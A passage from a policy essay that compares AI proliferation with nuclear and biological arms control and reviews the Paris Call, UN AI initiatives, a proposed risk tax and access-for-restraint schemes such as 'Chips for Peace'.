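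Zheng attributes the nuclear system's success against terrorists to controls on materials, governments' duty to supervise companies and individuals, and a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng thinks the international community cannot rely on material controls or numerical limits for AI, because models, data and computing power are already too widespread. Governments could still supervise their own companies and agree that certain uses are unacceptable.

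Free copying also makes a single failure far worse than it was with nuclear exports. India's plutonium came from one reactor and was enough for only a few bombs, so other exporters could still learn from the mistake. If one country publishes the weights of a dangerous model, every other supplier's restraint becomes largely ineffective within days. A suppliers' agreement on AI would therefore need almost every capable developer to take part, whereas the nuclear agreement achieved a good deal with seven countries.

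### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a pathogen can also multiply from a small sample and the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons outright but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

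Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and American defence research. AI companies and armed forces could raise the same two objections to inspections of their data centres.

The convention has still had some effect. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and members must ban them in their own laws. The United States and China could probably reach a similar agreement on AI misuse, with a clear prohibition, national laws and little verification. The agreement would give police a basis for prosecuting offenders and embarrass any government that sheltered them.

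Practical difficulty has probably protected the world from biological weapons at least as much as the law has. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons and failed. It turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If AI can supply the practical knowledge that such groups lack, preventing biological attacks will depend more on the legal ban, which has no verification.

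### Existing law and a tax on risk

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, want governments to affirm that this duty covers AI that could help with such weapons. Such an affirmation would avoid years of treaty negotiations and bind countries that have laboratories, DNA suppliers or cloud providers but no AI companies. Its effect would depend on enforcement, which is weakest in the countries Qi worries about.

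Pan and Cheng argue that inspections modelled on nuclear ones are no longer enough now that strong models run on local hardware. They also point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has no mandate to monitor AI models.

Their alternative is to treat the danger the way economists treat pollution, as a harm that producers impose on other people. Governments would tax an AI product according to how much it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A developer could lower its tax by adding safeguards, restricting access or helping to detect weapons programmes. Countries and companies that took proper care could form a club with free trade in chips, while others would face tariffs and moderate export controls.

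Such a tax would give companies a reason they now lack to hesitate before publishing a dangerous model. Pan and Cheng expect it to do little harm to innovation, since DeepSeek's methods had cut the cost of language models by as much as 96%. But the same saving helps people who would never pay the tax, such as someone who downloads a model and trains it further. Pan and Cheng also largely concede that nobody can yet estimate precisely how much a given model adds to the risk of a rare attack. The club might last longer than the tax, because countries will want chips to serve their users even when training needs few of them.

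### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting to try to bring governments and AI companies together, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had already issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). In September, leaders from more than 20 countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France did not sign (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*).

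The number of signers depends on the date and the list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries, including France, Canada and Norway, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The counts may differ because the document is open to new signers, as *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports.

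The absentees matter more than the signatories. As of 10 November, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Neither published list includes a Chinese company, so the call does not bind the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

The signers promise common methods for testing frontier models, a shared public collection of test results, and better reporting of serious incidents. Developers also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate" and to build ways to shut down their models. The call sets no shared limit on risk, and Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak.

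The Dutch government's text says developers must be able to shut down operations "within their control". That phrase is the most important one for the spread of AI, because a published copy of a model is outside its developer's control and the promise therefore does not cover it. The text does mention abliteration, a technique that changes a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. The developers acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open models, but make no specific promises.

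One signer, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, could act on that sentence without waiting for governments by refusing to host model versions whose makers have removed the safeguards. This might keep casual users from finding the files, though determined ones would find them elsewhere.

Macron also wants governments to require companies to accept the call's principles before they can access their markets. This would pressure companies that sell AI in Europe or Japan, including cloud companies that host Chinese open models. It would not affect a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money at home.

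### The United Nations

The UN has a scientific panel to provide evidence on AI and an annual dialogue to discuss it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" from the General Assembly. It came out on 1 July 2026, and the first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations (2026)). According to Fudan University, the panel's 40 experts record where scientists agree and disagree but do not prescribe policies. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports the panel's warning that AI could do catastrophic damage, either on its own or through misuse.

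The panel could help governments prepare for the spread of AI, but it cannot slow it. Much of the evidence on the capability lag comes from British and American government testers or from companies with a commercial interest. Regular estimates from a body with both Chinese and American members would be harder for either side to dismiss. An annual report may be too slow, though, since an open-weight model can match the frontier in half a year.

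The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that every country now had "a seat at the table", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. The dialogue will meet again in New York in 2027.

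At a special summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that military AI was within the reach of armed groups as well as states (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

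The framework could slow the release of the most dangerous open models if it required developers to run common tests before publishing weights. But the countries where those developers work would have to take part, and the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI. A General Assembly resolution would not be binding. The Security Council can issue binding orders, as it did with Resolution 1540, but either the United States or China could veto them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline he set.

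Another part of the UN programme would speed up the spread of AI. Guterres has proposed a global fund to provide skills, data and affordable computing power, and more than 20 countries have nominated centres for a training network. Participants in Barbados suggested regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share. A pool of 1,000 H100 chips, running for a year at 40% of full speed, could train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times what DeepSeek used for V3. The effect of such pools on proliferation therefore depends on whether members may train large models on them or only run existing ones.

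### Why many countries see exclusion

India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century, and its leaders have called the treaty "nuclear apartheid" because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Many members also resent the slow pace of disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans all nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

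An AI agreement written only by the United States and China would meet the same objection, with better reason, because nearly all countries want AI, while most never wanted a bomb. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said that a handful of countries could not decide AI's future (United Nations in India (2026)). Civil society groups at the Geneva dialogue asked for an approach to AI led by the Global South, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

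Some richer countries share the concern. A 2025 proposal co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urges mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. Otherwise, countries without their own leading models or the hardware to train them would have to choose "between dependence and weakness", as quoted in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Supporters see this as self-defence, but for anyone who wants a limit on frontier models, it would add another capable developer. Falling costs make such a project more affordable every year.

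These countries also have practical reasons to care about proliferation. A small state may have few specialists to respond when criminals attack its banks or hospitals. When asked, Mottley said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. So an agreement is possible, but it would have to offer these countries more than restrictions.

### Access in return for restraint

The nuclear precedent suggests offering countries help with a technology in exchange for accepting controls on it. Under "Atoms for Peace", which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology, and it later tied this help to inspections. In 2024 the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed an AI version called "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits and stop outsiders from undermining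 the rules.

A monitored cloud service would be the safest way to deliver those benefits. The supplier would keep the weights in its own data centres and give the partner country's hospitals, schools and companies access over the internet. It could log requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts. The partner would promise to screen DNA orders, report large clusters of chips, make its hosting companies check their customers, and test any powerful model before letting anyone publish it. The supplier would not have to recover the weights later, as the United States has spent decades doing with the weapons-grade uranium that Eisenhower's programme sent to research reactors around the world.

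The value of access to closed models depends on what a country can download for free. Open models trail the frontier by about six months, and the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles roughly every eight months. If other work follows the same pattern, the newest closed model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best free model. If the leading developers delayed open releases until the lag reached a year, the advantage would grow to about 2.8 times. Access is therefore a stronger inducement when the United States and China also restrain open release, though countries that rely on open models would see the delay as another form of exclusion.

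The offer must also compete with national projects. As training gets cheaper, a country can afford to build a better model of its own, so it gives up more by promising not to. Computing power may remain a valuable inducement for longer, since even a free model needs chips to serve millions of people.

The main objection is that countries would depend on a foreign company, which could read a government's requests, raise its prices, or cut off service on orders from Washington or Beijing. Smaller countries will have noticed how abruptly Washington's chip rules for China changed. Mottley wants the buyer to have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. That would protect a country from a dangerous model, but not from losing one it depends on.

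Countries that import reactor fuel have also feared being cut off for political reasons. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of fuel in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply this way but comply with their safeguards obligations. For AI, an international body could reserve capacity in several countries' data centres, or partners could have contracts with both American and Chinese suppliers. A partner with two suppliers could switch if one cut it off, but a malicious user there could switch too, unless both suppliers followed the same safety guidelines.
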